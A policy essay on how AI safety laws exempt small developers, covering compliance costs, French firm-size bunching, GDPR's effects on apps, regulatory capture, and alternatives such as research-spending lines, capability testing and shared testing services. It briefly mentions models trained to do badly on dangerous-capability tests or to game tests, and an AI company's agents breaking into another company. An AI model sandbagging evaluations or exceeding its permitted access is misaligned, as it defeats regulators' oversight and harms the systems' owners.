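Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used several language models to estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply with a draft of New York's RAISE Act, which required regular outside audits. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The final version is closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

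*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) cites an official wage of $100.61 an hour for lawyers. At that wage, the highest estimates equal about $283,000 in the first year and $161,000 in each later year. The same article quotes the head of a payments company, who thought a proposed federal reporting rule for AI developers could cost each one up to $815,500 a year. The government had expected the rule to take a total of 5,000 hours across up to 15 companies, or about $34,000 each at the lawyers' wage. The table compares the higher figures with the revenue of three developers.

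| Cost | Developer with $5 million in revenue | Developer with $500 million | Developer with $50 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year, $283,000 | 5.7% | 0.06% | 0.0006% |
| Each later year, $161,000 | 3.2% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| Highest outside estimate, $815,500 a year | 16% | 0.16% | 0.002% |

The smallest developer's burden is 10,000 times the largest one's, relative to revenue. The gap may be wider, because small companies often have to hire consultants. Rinehart found a market rate of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants, while California's official estimate for similar work used $56.40.

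But revenue is a misleading measure for a company funded mainly by investors. At the prices assumed earlier, a training run that crosses California's threshold of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. The first-year paperwork would add 0.2% to that, or 0.6% at the highest estimate. At Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations, where a run costs about $14 million, it would add 2% or 6%. Cost is therefore a weak reason to exempt a company that trains above California's threshold, unless the law also requires expensive tests or safeguards.

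A safety duty's value to the public may not depend on the company's revenue. Suppose a company could cause a disaster costing $10 billion. A duty that costs $283,000 a year is worth imposing if it cuts the yearly chance of that disaster by more than about one in 35,000, regardless of how many customers the company has. The case for an exemption is stronger if the duty would force the company to close. If the public would then lose products worth $20 million a year, the duty would have to cut the yearly chance of disaster by about one in 500 to be worth imposing.

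### French companies with 49 workers

A size exemption gives companies a reason to stay small. In France, a company that reaches 50 workers must fund a works council with at least 0.3% of its payroll, set up a health and safety committee and send the government detailed monthly reports on its staff contracts. It also faces greater liability for workplace accidents and higher costs when it dismisses ten or more people.

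Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the effect using tax records from 1995 to 2007. The records cover about 2.2 million French companies a year, and the main analysis uses about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of companies normally falls smoothly as size increases, but France had unusually many companies with 46 to 49 workers and far fewer with 50. Companies above the threshold were also scarcer than expected. From that shortfall, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

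That sounds small, but it applies to every worker once the company hires its fiftieth. With 49 workers the company pays 49 wages. With 50 it pays

50 × 1.023 = 51.15 wages

so the fiftieth worker costs as much as 2.15 workers would have cost before. A company that wants 50 workers will often stop at 49, while one that wants 200 will accept the cost.

Garicano and colleagues estimate the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, largely because French wages can't fall easily and the duties therefore raise unemployment. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3%, and small companies' profits would rise by about 7% because they would pay lower wages without bearing the duties. The study compares France with an imaginary France that has no such duties, so it doesn't show whether applying them to every company would be better. It also leaves out the benefits the duties are meant to bring, such as fewer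 workplace injuries.

California's $500 million revenue line should distort companies' behavior much less. Suppose crossing it costs $815,500 a year and a company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit. The company would need about $8 million in extra sales to cover that cost, so staying below the line would be more profitable only if its revenue would otherwise fall between $500 million and about $508 million. A developer that expects its sales to double would have to give up nearly all of that growth to remain exempt.

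It is easier to stay under a compute threshold. A developer that planned a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 6% and probably lose very little performance. It could also dispute how the operations are counted. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list questions that anyone writing a compute rule has to answer, such as whether to include failed runs that the company restarts, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. They warn that companies would have a reason to game the answers, and that regulators would then spend their time auditing training methods without making anyone safer.

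### When small companies get little relief

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018, applies to companies of almost every size. Its effects give some idea of what happens when small companies bear most of the same duties as large ones.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third in 2018, from 2.8 million, and the rate of new apps fell by 47%. Of the 650 German app developers they surveyed in 2019, 85% complained of administrative burdens, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

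The apps that left had few users, so their departure probably did little harm. The fall in new apps matters more. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total, so the law also discouraged apps that would have succeeded, presumably because developers could not tell in advance which ones would. Janßen and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, the fall in new apps would reduce the value consumers get from apps by 32%, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

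Oxford's Human Centred Computing group (2022) objected that the study has no comparison group and that other changes in Google's store may explain many of the app exits. The evidence on new apps is somewhat stronger, because the number of new apps in Apple's store also fell by half. But European privacy law applied to Apple's apps too, so Apple's data can't show what would have happened without the law.

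Customers can also push a market towards large companies. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used through 2018 for services such as advertising and visitor counts. One week after the privacy law took effect, the websites' use of suppliers had fallen by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share.

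Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3% higher. The rebound may mean that the harm to competition was temporary, or that website owners stopped worrying, since regulators fined nobody in this industry until late 2020.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have chosen large suppliers partly to limit their own legal risk. A hospital choosing an AI model could reason the same way. Even if the law required safety documents only from large developers, the hospital might ask a small developer for them too, and buy elsewhere if the developer had none.

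### AI since January 2026

Nobody seems to have published evidence that AI developers are staying below California's thresholds, or that small developers have closed because of the law. The state's first summaries of serious incidents aren't due until January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Those summaries will be anonymous and won't cover company growth or training plans.

Bunching would also be hard to detect. The French study could compare hundreds of thousands of companies, while Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. Few of them publish their training compute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have little to gain from keeping one model below the threshold, because they already face the fuller duties due to their other models. A large retailer or software company about to train its first big model would have a stronger reason to stay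 just below it.

A company may respond to regulation by keeping a product out of a market. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) cites Meta's refusal to release an advanced model in the European Union, which Meta blamed on uncertain regulation. Meta could easily have afforded the paperwork, so legal uncertainty can discourage large companies too. The same paper finds that the act is especially burdensome for small companies and individual developers, who often lack the legal knowledge to interpret it.

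### Do incumbents want rules that keep rivals out?

Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules to serve themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear. The strongest form of the theory is that large developers ask for expensive rules because they can afford them and their smaller rivals can't.

The companies' positions fit that theory poorly. The table includes a Massachusetts proposal, which The Information describes in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, and OpenAI's endorsement, which CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

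| Bill or proposal | Who would bear the main duties | Companies' positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million in compute | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs; Elon Musk backed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Anthropic backed it; OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
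| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Big developers, which would hire independent evaluators every four months | Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Developers with high AI spending | OpenAI backed it |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, 2026 | Developers with high AI revenue or research spending | Anthropic wrote it |

The large companies have disagreed, and three of them opposed the first major bill. The main duties in all five proposals fall on companies that are large or can pay for very large training runs. Anthropic has raised its proposed revenue threshold from about $100 million in 2025 to $500 million in 2026, which would exempt more of its rivals. Paperwork that adds 0.2% to the cost of a training run won't keep out a company that can afford the run.

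There is better support for a weaker form of the theory, that large companies try to keep the rules for themselves light and uniform. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would write the main provisions of state laws into federal law and then override the state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Anthropic's draft would also have overridden state laws. Hashim calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and sees Anthropic's business interests behind it. Small developers would also benefit from a single national rule, but large ones have the most to gain from weak duties that apply mainly to them.

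Smaller developers have objected to the large companies' influence. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the requests of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and links to a protest by Cohere, a much smaller Canadian developer, about who gets to define the rules. Lobbying budgets are also unequal. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). That is about 20 times the first-year compliance estimate, though Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI safety.

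Companies also have an innocent reason to want common rules. In Choi and colleagues' release model, each of two companies can gain by skipping testing to release first, but if both skip it, each ends up $50 million worse off than if both had tested. A law requiring testing would let both avoid that loss without excluding anyone. Neither company could get this result if it tested and the other did not.

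The two motives imply different views of exemptions. A company that wants to keep rivals out should oppose exemptions for small companies, because compliance costs would stop those rivals. A company that wants relief from the race can accept exemptions, as long as the exempt companies are too small to take many of its customers. Anthropic's proposals fit the second motive better. OpenAI's change of position is harder to interpret. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and backed outside audits in September 2026, but by then it was much larger and its own agents had broken into another company. It was also by then the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

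### Regulating companies by their research spending

Five alternatives could replace or supplement today's exemptions. The table shows which developers each would reach and how a company might get around it.

| Alternative | Developers it reaches | Ways around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research-spending line | Well-funded labs, including those without sales | Split the work among companies, or build on another developer's open model |
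| Tested capability | Any developer with a dangerous model, however small | Avoid testing, or train the model to do badly on tests |
| Duties in steps | Every developer above the lowest line, with more duties for larger ones | Stop just below the next step |
| Compulsory insurance | Every developer that must hold a policy | Buy a policy from an insurer the company owns |
| Shared testing service | Developers that choose to use it | Stay away |

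Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for the first alternative. Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. The second condition would cover a fast-growing lab in the year it plans to pass the threshold, rather than the year after.

They compare AI developers to banks. American regulators supervise banks as whole companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs are approved one at a time, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. An AI developer resembles a bank if the danger depends partly on how well it guards its research secrets, vets its staff or controls the models it uses internally. A rule about individual models might cover none of these practices.

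A rule that assesses each model separately could also miss dangerous combinations. Suppose a developer has one model that works well autonomously but can provide little information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that can provide more. Each alone might not be dangerous enough to trigger the rule, but together they could be. Many small models working together raise the same problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations.

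They also argue that a high spending threshold protects competition by exempting start-ups, and lets regulators concentrate their few experts on the companies that matter most. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, but the proposal predates that job and would cover OpenAI.

The main objection to this rule is that a dangerous model can be cheap to develop. A lab that spent $900 million a year, all of it on training, could pay for about six runs of 10^26 operations and still be exempt. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. A developer of efficient open-weight models, such as Z.ai, could therefore escape this rule as easily as California's.

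### Letting test results decide

A trigger based on capability would apply to any model that could do serious harm, whatever it cost. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal testing centre, CAISI, define frontier models by their relevant capabilities and update the definition regularly. That would exempt harmless models that use a lot of compute and cover distilled and other compressed models that keep much of a larger model's skill.

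Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a rule would discourage companies from looking for danger. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and has a 20% chance of finding a capability that triggers $5 million in duties. The expected cost of testing is

$100,000 + 20% × $5 million = $1.1 million

while a company that doesn't test pays nothing. They add that dangerous capabilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts still disagree about which test results should cause concern.

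Lawmakers could reverse the incentive by treating a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. A developer would then face $5 million in duties for an untested model, while testing would still cost $1.1 million on average, so it would test. Europe's AI Act works somewhat like this above 10^25 operations, since a developer can escape the extra duties by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones. An outside tester would have to run or check the tests, because the developer would profit from a reassuring result. The law would also need a simple first screen, such as a low compute threshold, so that not every student project would have to be tested.

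### Gradual duties, insurance and shared tests

Lawmakers can reduce the incentive to stay below a threshold by adding duties in steps. SB 53 and the European code of practice already have two levels each. The European code sets basic requirements for all providers of general-purpose models and adds safety and security requirements for providers of models with systemic risk (Soder and Prović, 2025, *From Code to Compliance*). If duties costing $800,000 a year arrived in four equal steps, a company would save only $200,000 a year by staying just below any one of them.

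Duties that rise in steps with revenue are still lightest for small companies, including any that are dangerous. A blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would address part of this problem by holding every covered developer's safety framework to minimum federal standards, with independent checks. That would prevent a covered company from satisfying the law with a weak framework, but whether the standards apply to small developers depends on who counts as covered.

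Compulsory insurance would replace the size threshold with a premium that depends on risk, so a careless start-up could pay more than a careful large company. The main objection is that insurers have no past AI catastrophes to base premiums on.

A shared testing service would spread the fixed cost of testing across developers. Suppose a set of tests for biological and cyber risks costs $5 million to build and $50,000 to run on each model. A developer alone would pay $5.05 million to test its first model, while twenty developers sharing the tests would pay $300,000 each. CAISI, which OpenAI's blueprint would strengthen, could provide such a service. Ziosi and co-authors write that California also needs to build its capacity for outside testing.

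A shared testing service would help developers that want to be careful but can't afford their own testers. Developers that would rather not know about their models' risks could avoid it unless the law required testing. The tests could also become less reliable over time if developers trained their models to pass them, so the testers would have to keep some questions secret and replace them often.
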